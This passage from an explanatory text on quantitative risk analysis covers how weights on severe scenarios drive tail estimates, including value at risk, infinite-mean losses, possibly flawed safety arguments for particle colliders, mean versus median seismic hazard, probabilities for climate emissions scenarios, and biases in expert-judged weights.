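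This is a problem because the severe scenario's weight is usually the hardest to estimate. Two analysts might put it at 1% and 10%, consider their figures rough, and agree on everything else, yet their estimates of the chance of a loss above 100 would differ by a factor of nine.

The forecast within the severe scenario matters as much as the scenario's weight. Doubling the forecast's median from 50 to 100 raises the chance of a loss above 100 by almost the same amount as doubling the weight. For the largest losses, the forecast's spread matters even more. Raising its log standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 makes a loss above 1,000 about 17 times as likely. Analysts who spend weeks debating whether the weight is 4% or 6%, then take the spread from the milder scenarios, have probably focused on the less important estimate.

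### The jump in value at risk

A small change in a scenario's weight can make VaR jump. Suppose a disaster costing $1,000 billion has a probability of 0.9%, and the loss is otherwise $1 billion. The chance of losing more than $1 billion is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is $1 billion. If the disaster's probability rises to 1.1%, the 99% VaR becomes $1,000 billion. The expected loss rises only from about $10 billion to $12 billion. ES also rises modestly, from about $900 billion to $1,000 billion, because the disaster already makes up nine-tenths of the worst 1% of cases at the lower probability.

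In the running example, VaR rises steadily as the severe weight rises, because the scenarios' losses overlap. It would jump if the scenarios were far apart. With a severe median of 5,000 instead of 50, raising the severe weight from 0.9% to 1.1% would lift the 99% VaR from about 71 to about 1,300. If a government sized its reserve fund by VaR, the fund's size would then depend on a difference of 0.2 percentage points, which no forecaster could defend. A reserve based on ES avoids the jump, but it requires an estimate of the average loss in the disaster, which may be just as hard to defend.

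### A scenario with an infinite mean

The lognormal has a finite mean, but some distributions used for extreme losses do not. Suppose that in the severe scenario the probability of a loss greater than x is 25/x for every x above 25. The median is still 50, and the chance of a loss above 100 is 25%, close to the 24.4% with the lognormal. The two versions are similar up to the mixture's 99% VaR, which rises from 118 to 127.

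Their means are completely different. Losses between $100 billion and $1,000 billion in the new severe scenario contribute $2.9 billion to the mixture's expected loss. Losses between $1,000 billion and $10,000 billion contribute another $2.9 billion, because they are a tenth as likely and ten times as large, and the same holds for every further factor of ten. The sum therefore grows without limit, so the expected loss and ES are both infinite. Reducing the scenario's weight, even to one in a million, would still leave the mean infinite.

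Actual losses cannot exceed what there is to lose. If losses are capped at $1,000 billion, the expected loss is $9.1 billion, and if they are capped at $100,000 billion, roughly a year of world output, it is $14.8 billion. Analysts can use a capped estimate if they report the cap with it. Exceedance probabilities and VaR are finite even without a cap. Simulation is a poor way to detect an infinite expected loss, because the average of a finite number of draws is always finite. That average varies from run to run with the few largest losses, but an analyst who ran the simulation only once would not notice.

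### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The severe scenario can also be one that the analysts never wrote down, in which their own model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, develop this point for risks with tiny calculated probabilities and enormous stakes. If a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is a mixture of two cases:

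P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

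The correction matters only for very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues point out that a second term of 0.001% would double an estimate of 0.001% but raise an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%. In the running example, suppose the analysts allow a 1% chance that their whole model is inadequate, and that if it is inadequate, a loss above 100 has a probability of 10% and a loss above 1,000 a probability of 5%. The overall chance of a loss above 100 then rises only from 1.25% to 1.34%, but the chance of a loss above 1,000 rises about eightfold, from 0.007% to 0.057%.

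Ord and colleagues distinguish three sources of failure: the underlying theory, the model that applies it to the case at hand, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

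The frequency of such failures is hard to measure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. They treat retractions as a lower bound on serious errors, many of which never lead to a retraction. They also cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly through rounding and transcription errors.

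Their main case is the safety of particle accelerators. An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), in New York State, put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural cosmic rays, and nobody could have observed an Earth that had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had run for five years.

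#### How much risk to assign if the argument fails

The least reliable input to the formula is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The table fixes the report's figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
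| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The answer ranges over five orders of magnitude, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea which value is right. They instead calculate how low it would have to be for a risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the overall probability that it destroys the Earth must be below about 1.5 in ten million, given a population of 6.5 billion. If the safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. They think it is too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

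That puts the burden of proof on the defenders of the experiment, which is reasonable given the stakes, but it doesn't show that the figure is close to 0.15%. A better starting point is the probability that an informed person would have assigned from the other evidence, since they would return to it if the argument turned out to be worthless. The RHIC case shows that this other evidence can be strong. After correcting the gap, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier bound. A safety argument can therefore be flawed even when there is very little danger, although a record of harmless flaws is biased because nobody would be around to record a fatal one.

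The two probabilities in the second term must also refer to the same kind of flaw. If "flawed" includes every rounding error, flaws are common but most leave the conclusion intact, so the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is barely higher than without one. If it includes only errors that destroy the argument, that chance is larger but the flaws are much rarer. Combining the 11% error rate from journals with the risk given a total failure would therefore exaggerate the danger. Ord and colleagues partly avoid this by requiring theories and models to be adequate for the purpose, not exactly correct, but their error statistics don't make the same distinction.

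A possible flaw in a risk calculation matters much only when the outcome is far more likely if the calculation is wrong. Suppose a lottery ticket has a calculated one in ten million chance of winning, and there is a one in a thousand chance that someone has rigged the draw. Unless the buyer is connected to the cheats, the ticket's chance in a rigged draw is still about one in ten million, because the rigging could favour any ticket. The possibility of rigging therefore barely changes the estimate.

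#### Objections to the argument

Extra uncertainty could in principle lower an estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree, but point out that if the calculated probability is almost zero, nearly any alternative value is higher. If it is close to 100%, nearly any alternative is lower. Their argument is sound, but it shows only the direction of the correction, not its size.

Ord and colleagues argue that a safety case can succeed even though any argument may be wrong, because independent arguments shrink the remaining risk when all of them would have to fail together. The LHC's safety analysis of black holes offered three arguments. Several theories imply that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have revealed any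 danger. If that argument also failed, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars would rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. If three independent arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a billion. But these arguments share authors and much of their physics. If a single mistake with a probability of one in ten thousand would undermine all three, the chance that they all fail is at least one in ten thousand.

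This is why extremely small published figures deserve suspicion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the black-hole analysis, mentioned disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Even if the chance of a flaw in the analysis were one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times larger.

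The most serious objection is that the reasoning would forbid almost everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. This works for pencils but is less convincing for research, where nobody can show that the unknown consequences of running an experiment and of not running it balance. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay comparing warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, considers the related worry that anyone could block anything by claiming high enough stakes. It responds that this worry hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. If so, the flawed-argument correction hardly matters there either, since it has little effect on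 an estimate of 5% or 10%.

Finally, the argument applies to itself. If there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million because of the remaining 10%. That is a hundred times the report's figure. The arithmetic is right, and the most severe scenario again governs the result.

### Mean or median hazard in earthquake engineering

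Earthquake engineers also disagree over how much influence the most severe scenario should have. Their hazard curves give the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed each strength. Each branch of a logic tree produces its own curve, and the mean hazard is the mixture of these curves. To find the median hazard at each strength of shaking, engineers sort the branches' probabilities and take the one at which the accumulated weight reaches 50%. OpenQuake calculates other percentiles of the branches in the same way. These percentiles describe disagreement between branches, whereas VaR is a percentile of losses.

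In the running example, the probability of a loss above $100 billion is 0.0002%, 0.14% or 24.4%, depending on the scenario. The mean is 1.25%. The median is 0.0002%, because the mild scenario has more than half the weight, and the 90th percentile is 0.14%. If the severe scenario made such a loss certain, the mean would rise to 5.03%, but the median and the 90th percentile would not change.

Hadjian (2004), in *Earthquake Reliability of Structures*, gives figures for an example site. They measure shaking as peak ground acceleration in units of g (the acceleration due to gravity).

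| Yearly exceedance probability | Median curve | Mean curve | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.044 g | 0.045 g | 1.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.19 g | 0.22 g | 1.16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45 g | 0.56 g | 1.24 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.82 g | 1.03 g | 1.26 |

The mean and median curves nearly coincide for common shaking but separate as shaking becomes rarer. They differ more in probability than in acceleration. Interpolating between the median figures suggests that the yearly chance of shaking above 0.56 g is about 1 in 23,000 on the median curve, compared with 1 in 10,000 on the mean curve. Hadjian also fitted lognormal distributions to the spread between the branches. These matched the medians fairly well but underestimated the means by 9% to 16%, with the largest error for the rarest shaking.

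Part of the discrepancy may come from averaging in a different direction. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues (2014) explain in a footnote to *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* that analysts can compute the mean curve by percentile averaging or, correctly, as a mixture, and that the results can differ. They add that, in published studies, researchers very rarely state which method they used.

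#### The case for each

*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (McGuire, Cornell and Toro, 2005) argues that if a decision requires a single hazard curve, the mean is always preferable to a percentile. It says the mean is consistent with modern interpretations of probability, precedents in safety goals, and cost-benefit analysis. The cost-benefit argument is the strongest, since only the mean gives the correct expected loss when an engineer multiplies probabilities by costs. *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti, 2023) quotes a textbook that calls the mean the nearly universal choice, and notes that the alternative is usually the 85th or 90th percentile.

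In 2005, Abrahamson and Bommer observed that the mean hazard curve is highly sensitive to the most severe alternatives in the logic tree. Douglas and colleagues found this effect when they compared hazard studies. The mean and median differed widely in the most elaborate studies, which often include more extreme branches, but were generally similar in a Europe-wide study.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, two American institutions, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, assessed the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear power plants. According to Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, the two sets of median curves were broadly similar, but Livermore's wider spread between branches produced significantly higher means. If the branches' probabilities are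 lognormal with a log standard deviation of σ, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. That factor is 1.6 for σ = 1 and 7.4 for σ = 2, so if two teams had the same median but one was less certain, with σ = 2 instead of 1, its mean would be 4.5 times as high.

Critics of the mean can fairly ask whether a team should be able to raise the official hazard by adding one extreme branch. Cornell responded in 1992 by keeping a study's median curve but multiplying it by a mean-to-median ratio from studies that had estimated their uncertainty more carefully. This limits the effect of a single added branch without discarding the tail. Using the median alone also limits that effect, but it does so by ignoring the severe branches, which is hard to justify if they describe real possibilities. If a severe branch is a mistake, the remedy is to reduce its weight or remove it.

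Percentiles across branches also have the defect of depending on how the analysts draw the tree. Suppose the analysts replace the three scenarios of the running example with one branch whose forecast is the mixture. Their beliefs about next year's losses don't change, and the mean chance of a loss above 100 stays at 1.25%, but the median jumps from 0.0002% to 1.25%. Seismologists face this choice when they decide whether to model earthquakes as striking at random across a region or as coming from faults whose positions they don't know. The two approaches can give nearly the same mean curve but very different percentiles.

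#### Does the mean describe the true hazard?

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), reject the view that the mean is simply the hazard. They imagine two boys with biased coins. Tim has two, which come up heads with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks a boy at random before each toss, and then one of his coins at random, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But a logic tree resembles a case in which the same unknown boy always tosses the same unknown coin, so the long-run frequency of heads is 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, never 0.54.

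Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that analysts should report the whole distribution of branch results and treat it as a sample from a wider range of possible models. They warn that testing only the mean against earthquake records can lead scientists to reject reliable models. They also say that the mean is no more justified than the median or the mode as a single summary of the distribution.

The coin example supports the first conclusion but not the last. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.54 whether or not the coin will change afterwards. Tim's coins have half the probability, so 0.4 would count as a median, but anyone who sold a $1 bet on heads for 40 cents would lose 14 cents on average. An engineer choosing how strong to make one building faces a similar bet and so needs the mean. A scientist comparing a model with decades of records needs to know which coin is in use, which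 can't be determined from the mean.

Another objection is that branch weights are not real probabilities, because no model in the tree is true. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this is a problem only for someone who believes the branches represent true models. A common interpretation is that a weight is the probability that a model is the one that should be used. This allows the weights to be combined as probabilities, but it makes them harder to check, and Zanetti doubts that experts can supply precise weights.

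Interest in percentiles is growing again, mostly as a supplement to the mean. *Uses of epistemic uncertainties in the USGS National Seismic Hazard Models* (2023) describes an increasing need for percentile curves in the US model. In Canada, where engineers use the mean for most designs, *Characterizing Uncertainty in the Canadian National Seismic Hazard Model* calls for renewed attention to the 84th, 90th and 95th percentiles. These can show engineers how far the branches disagree, but they can miss a severe branch with little weight. In the running example, all three percentiles equal the middle scenario's 0.14% chance of a loss above $100 billion, because the severe scenario has only the last 5% of the weight.

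## Where scenario weights come from, and whether scenarios should have them

In the running example, the chance of a loss above $100 billion is almost proportional to the severe scenario's weight of 5%, which is invented. In real applications, such as banks' economic scenarios or forecasts of AI futures, analysts can take weights from past frequencies, a probabilistic model that generates the scenarios, expert judgement, or a convention that every scenario counts equally. All four methods work worst for rare scenarios.

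### Four sources of weights

To use past frequencies, analysts count how many comparable years or cases fell into each scenario's category and divide by the total. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, mentions population growth, where past rates supply a range of plausible future ones. For a rare scenario, the count is usually zero. A scenario with a true probability of 5% a year has a 36% chance of never occurring in 20 years. Twenty years without it are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any yearly probability up to 14%, so analysts cannot use such a record to distinguish a weight of 1% from one of 10%. Counting also assumes that the future resembles the past. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) points out that the 20th century differed in important ways from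 the 19th, so it may be imprudent to base policy on the assumption that the 21st will resemble the 20th.

Analysts using a probabilistic model describe each uncertain input by a distribution, run the model thousands of times, and weight each scenario by the share of runs that fall in it. Suppose economic growth is normally distributed with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Growth above 5% then gets a weight of 2.3%. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, that weight is 9.1%, four times as much, while the weight of growth below 2% rises only from 16% to 25%. The weights of rare scenarios therefore depend heavily on the assumed spread of the inputs, which is hard to estimate. A model also gives no weight to anything outside its structure, however many times it is run. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, models typically miss breakthroughs in energy technology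 and the loss of a major ice sheet, because these would change the causes and effects that the models represent.

A related method starts from existing scenarios. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* compares the carbon dioxide emissions in many simulated futures with the emissions that would produce each standard climate scenario. This gives relative likelihoods, such as one scenario being three times as probable as another. Turning these likelihoods into weights still requires an exhaustive set of scenarios.

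Experts can draw on knowledge missing from both the records and the models. Methods range from asking one person for a best estimate to structured elicitation, in which an interviewer obtains several estimates of the same quantity and checks them against each other. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns that experts are prone to overconfidence, that careful procedures reduce this but cannot eliminate it, and that there is no generally accepted way to select experts or combine their answers. People also have little feeling for small probabilities, so an expert who considers a scenario very unlikely might write down 1% or 5% with equal conviction.

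Past long-range energy forecasts give some idea of how wrong specialists can be. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, shows that the US Energy Information Administration repeatedly revised to earlier dates its projection of when China's energy use would overtake that of the United States, and China still overtook sooner than projected. He adds that nobody could plausibly claim to predict US oil or gas prices to within 50% twenty years ahead.

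Equal weights require only a list of scenarios. In the running example, they would raise the expected loss from $7.3 billion to $30.8 billion and the chance of a loss above $100 billion from 1.25% to 8.2%. If the analysts then split the mild scenario into two versions with the same forecast, the severe scenario's weight would drop from a third to a quarter, and the two figures would fall to $23.5 billion and 6.1%, even though nothing about the world had changed.

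The maximum-entropy method is a more careful version of the same idea. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the method picks the most even distribution that agrees with what the analysts know. If they know nothing, it gives equal weights. If they know the mean loss in each scenario, and know from insurance prices that the overall expected loss is $7.34 billion, it gives weights of about 54%, 43% and 3.5%, compared with the 70%, 25% and 5% in the example. The chance of a loss above $100 billion is then 0.93%. Using the expected loss lowers the severe weight from 33% to near the assumed 5%. But the result still depends on how the analysts divided the possibilities into scenarios, and there is seldom a market price to use for rare disasters.

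### What a weight refers to

A scenario needs boundaries before anyone can estimate its weight. Storylines in climate research may specify population, income, energy technology and political attitudes over a century. If a storyline contains twenty details, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all are right is about 1%. If the details are exact values, that chance is practically zero. This is why, as Morgan notes about graphs, one can assign a probability to a region but not to a single line.

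*Global-Change Scenarios* offers two solutions. A few deep uncertainties, such as peace or war, may determine most of the other details, in which case adding those details lowers the scenario's probability only slightly. Or the scenario may stand for a "thick slice" of futures, all those that resemble it more than they resemble any other scenario in the set. An annual growth rate of 4% in the storyline then represents all high rates, and is exact only because a computer model needs a specific number.

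When each scenario stands for the range of outcomes closest to it, its weight depends on which other scenarios are in the set. Two of the best-known emissions scenarios, A2 and B1, put carbon emissions in 2100 at 30 and 5.2 billion tonnes. If they were the only two, A2 would stand for everything above the midpoint, 17.6 billion tonnes. Adding a third scenario at 20 billion would shrink A2's range to everything above 25 billion, so its weight would have to fall even if nobody had changed their mind about emissions. The loss forecast has to cover the same range as the weight. An analyst who calculates damages at exactly 30 billion tonnes, but gives them the probability of everything above 17.6 billion, will probably overstate the expected loss.

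The boundaries between scenarios are easy to draw on a single scale such as emissions. It is much harder to say where a world of growing globalisation ends and one of stagnating globalisation begins, so two experts who weight such scenarios may be weighting different sets of futures.

### The dispute over emissions scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The IPCC used six computer models to produce the scenarios and assigned them no probabilities because it judged that doing so was not possible. Schneider (2001), in the *Nature* article *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that fighting global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. Two months later, in the same journal, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) disagreed in *Identifying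 dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely.

The organisers of the IPCC scenarios called their six main ones "equally sound". They said this did not mean equally likely, but did not explain what it did mean. Users then supplied their own probabilities. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many counted scenarios or assumed that every value in the range was equally probable. Most later studies used only two or three of the 40 scenarios. Many scenario developers avoid offering an odd number of scenarios, because users tend to pick the middle one and treat it as the forecast.

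The best practical argument for Schneider's position is that the people who built the scenarios usually knew more about their likelihood than the people who had to guess it afterwards. The argument also applies to decisions, since a decision can imply a weight that nobody has stated. In the running example, a government that accepts the loss forecasts, holds $118 billion and considers this enough for 99% of cases has in effect given the severe scenario a weight of 5%.

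#### Objections to probabilities

Some opponents of scenario weights argue that socio-economic futures are unknowable in a way that physical ones are not. van Vuuren and Riahi, in *Probabilistic scenario analysis*, contrast the geophysical system, which follows physical laws and past relationships, with a social system whose response depends on people. But demographers routinely publish probabilistic projections of population, and economists do the same for growth. *Global-Change Scenarios* replies that anyone who accepts subjective probability can express weaker knowledge with wider ranges, though it concedes the ranges may become too wide to be useful.

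Another objection is that forecasts of human behaviour can change that behaviour. If governments cut emissions because a forecast gives rapid warming a high probability, rapid warming becomes less likely. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, regard this problem as largely intractable and conclude that it is still undecided whether probabilities are useful for adapting to climate change. *Global-Change Scenarios* argues that the concern is overstated for global emissions, because a set of scenarios would need extremely strong influence over its users, and those users would need extremely strong influence over the world's emissions.

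Even without such feedback, the right weight depends on who is using it. Suppose a high-emissions scenario has a probability of 40% without a new climate treaty and 5% with one, and the treaty has a 75% chance of success. An engineer designing a sea wall cannot influence the treaty and should use the average, 13.75%. A government deciding whether to support the treaty should compare 40% with 5%. If it used 13.75%, it would be judging the need for the treaty partly on the assumption that the treaty will succeed. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes the extreme form of this mistake, in which analysts exclude high emissions because they expect strict policies, and policymakers then conclude from the results that strict policies are unnecessary. A panel that publishes one set of weights for everyone will therefore mislead some readers. It can avoid this by publishing conditional weights, one set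 for each policy.

Lempert and colleagues object to agreeing on probabilities before choosing a policy. They describe climate change as a case of deep uncertainty, in which decision makers do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the values at stake. In their view, officials will tend to find an expert distribution credible if it suits the policies they already prefer, and scientists who see their task as reducing uncertainty may underestimate it. They also warn that people treat any published distribution as a true statement of likelihood, when it may be only a convenient summary of many model runs. Their alternative is to start from the available policies and look for the futures in which each would fail.

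The argument revived in 2020 over RCP8.5, a much-studied scenario with very high emissions. According to *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them*, from the business school EDHEC, Hausfather and Peters argued that researchers should never consider RCP8.5 because it is virtually impossible, while Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy disagreed. EDHEC comments that nobody can tell who is right without some probabilistic framework. In the DMDU Society's *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), researchers who specialise in decisions under deep uncertainty agreed that RCP8.5 is not among the most likely scenarios, but still opposed a single set of probabilities. Their position is closer to EDHEC's than it looks, because "not among the most likely" is itself a statement of probability. But the phrase is too vague to give an expected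 loss, since it fits a weight of 10% as well as 0.1%.

*Global-Change Scenarios* sensibly treats the case for probabilities as strongest when the scenarios differ mainly in one number, and weakest when they are complex narratives. It also finds probabilities more valuable when a set of scenarios has many different users, who cannot question the developers directly. The objections to weights are good reasons to publish several sets of them, or ranges, but anyone whose decision requires a single expected loss still needs weights.

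### A recent attempt to assign the probabilities

In *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) reduce the problem to one scale, the speed at which governments cut emissions. They use four steps to estimate that speed from the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by emitting one more tonne and also the tax economists would charge for it.

1. They take 5,905 published estimates of this cost, from 207 papers. The largest, about $110 million a tonne, would imply a tax far greater than world output. They therefore reduce the importance of estimates above a realistic limit (for example, a total tax equal to the world's spending on health care) and ignore those that would require a tax larger than world output.
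2. They shift the remaining distribution downwards, because governments have largely ignored economists' advice for decades. Its mean falls from about $157 a tonne to the price that emitters effectively pay, for which they try $30, $50 and $70.
3. They convert each price into a speed of emission cuts, using a model of the economy and the climate.
4. They simulate warming for twenty speeds, which represent twenty equally probable groups of policies, and average the twenty resulting distributions with equal weights. The result is a mixture.

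They also try a second route, which ignores the economists' estimates and uses the maximum-entropy distribution with the same mean price.

Both routes give a probability of a few per cent at most that warming in 2100 will stay below 1.5 °C. The summary puts the median at around 2.75 °C and the chance of more than 3 °C at 35% to 40%, but the results section gives a median of 2.9 to 3.0 °C, which would put that chance closer to 50%. One footnote also describes the cost estimates as dollars per tonne of carbon, while another describes them as dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. The two units differ by a factor of about 3.7, more than the variation in price that Rebonato and colleagues test.

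The close agreement between the two routes is weaker evidence that the method is robust than they take it to be, because both routes use the same mean price, climate models and conversion from price to speed. The agreement does show that the mean price matters much more than the shape of the distribution around it. That price rests on the assumption that future climate policy will on average be about as strict as today's carbon prices, which is a forecast that can't be derived mathematically.

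The results are more reassuring for the upper tail, where the 95th percentiles of warming differ by only about 0.1 °C between the economists' original distribution and the corrected ones. The 5th percentiles differ by 0.3 to 0.65 °C. The upper tail presumably depends more on the climate models and economic growth than on the policy weights. But Rebonato and colleagues exclude negative carbon prices (in effect, emissions subsidies) and acknowledge that including them would raise expected warming further.

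Rebonato and colleagues then apply the method to seven scenarios from Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, by working out how fast emissions fall in each. The results show that none of the seven combines slow growth with little warming, or fast growth with a lot of it. In the Net Zero scenario, the world economy grows by 90% between 2025 and 2050 and warming reaches 1.65 °C. In Climate Catastrophe, the economy grows by 34% and warming reaches 2.28 °C. An insurer who gave the seven scenarios weights adding up to 100% would give both missing combinations zero weight.

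### Biases in judged weights

Vivid detail makes a scenario seem more probable, although each added condition can only lower its probability. In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and another estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Students answered similarly, putting a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1%.

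In both cases the longer description supplied a cause that people had not thought of. This matters for severe scenarios, which analysts often describe in the most detail. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns that users may overrate an extreme scenario because it is vivid and because they assume the developers would include only scenarios they thought likely. The report suggests that when many different disasters are possible, it may be better to move all the scenarios somewhat towards the extreme than to give one disaster its own scenario. This avoids favouring a single story, but it mixes moderate losses with extreme ones, which is a serious drawback for a tail estimate.

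The other bias comes from what the list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on why a car might fail to start. When the list named six causes, people gave "all other problems" an average of 7.8%. For a second group, the researchers removed three of the named causes, which should have raised "all other problems" to 46.8%. It rose only to 14.0%. Experienced mechanics also gave too little weight to the missing causes. A catch-all scenario is equivalent to "all other problems", so experts will probably give it too little weight if the list names few scenarios.

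Craig Fox and Robert Clemen's general explanation, proposed in 2005, is that people start by dividing the probability equally among the items on the list, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that this bias was smaller for people who knew the subject well but also affected leading experts in decision analysis. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that lower and upper probabilities also depend on how the researcher divides the possibilities, so asking for ranges instead of single figures does not solve the problem.

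*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a linear model of this kind of judgement. A simple version is

stated weight = λ × believed weight + (1 − λ) × 1/K

where K is the number of items on the list and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the person adjusts. Suppose an expert believes in the weights of the running example and has a λ of 0.7. The next table shows the total weight the expert would state for the severe scenario if the list contained the original three scenarios, or if the analysts had split one of them into three parts.

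| Items on the list | Stated severe weight | Chance of a loss above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, middle, severe | 13.5% | 3.3% |
| Mild split into three | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| Severe split into three | 21.5% | 5.3% |

The expert's belief is 5% throughout, which corresponds to a chance of 1.25%. All three lists overstate the rare scenario because an equal share in each is well above 5%.

If the model is right, an analyst can undo the bias by asking an expert twice, with lists of different lengths. The severe weight drops by 4 percentage points when the list grows from three items to five. The equal share drops from 33.3% to 20%, or 13.3 points, so 1 − λ must be 4/13.3, or 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 × 33.3% from the first answer and dividing by 0.7 gives 5%, the original belief. Real answers are too noisy for an analyst to recover a weight this precisely, and an expert who remembers the first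 answer may repeat it. Giving different lists to different groups of experts is more practical, because a large gap between the groups' answers would at least show how much of the weight comes from the list.

### Experts who disagree about both the weight and the loss

Suppose one expert gives the severe scenario a weight of 2% and a loss of $20 billion, and another gives it 20% and $200 billion. For the first expert, the scenario adds $0.4 billion to the expected loss, and for the second it adds $40 billion. These average $20.2 billion. But if the analysts average the weights (11%) and the losses ($110 billion) separately and then multiply them, they get only $12.1 billion.

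The higher figure is correct if one expert is right about both numbers and each is equally likely to be that expert. If who is right about the weight is independent of who is right about the loss, the lower figure of $12.1 billion is correct. It is the average of four equally likely combinations, which add $0.4 billion, $4 billion, $4 billion and $40 billion. The next table compares the two assumptions, treating each expert's loss figure as exact.

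| Assumption | Overall weight | Mean loss if the scenario occurs ($ billion) | Contribution to expected loss ($ billion) | Chance of a loss above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert is right about both numbers | 11% | 184 | 20.2 | 10% |
| The two disagreements are unrelated | 11% | 110 | 12.1 | 5.5% |

The mean loss in the first row is well above the simple average because the scenario's occurrence is evidence about which expert is right. The second expert thought the scenario ten times as likely as the first expert did, so once it has occurred, the second expert, who predicted the larger loss, is probably right.

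An expert's scenario weights and loss estimates usually come from one view of how the world works, such as how easily AI systems could get out of control, so analysts should normally build each expert's complete mixture and then average the mixtures. Averaging the weights and losses separately is reasonable if different panels supplied them, or if the differences between experts look like random error in each number.

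The order can also matter in the other direction. If the first expert had said 20% and $20 billion, and the second 2% and $200 billion, each product would be $4 billion, and so would their average. Averaging first would again give $12.1 billion, three times as much. This pattern suggests that the experts drew the boundary of "severe" in different places, since a narrower definition of disaster makes it both rarer and more costly. The analysts should ask both experts about the same threshold before averaging.

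Some analysts use geometric means for such widely spread answers. The order of averaging then makes no difference, because the geometric mean of the products equals the product of the geometric means. In the original case both are $4 billion, which is only a fifth of the correct figure if the two experts are equally likely to be right.

### Why small weights are hard to check

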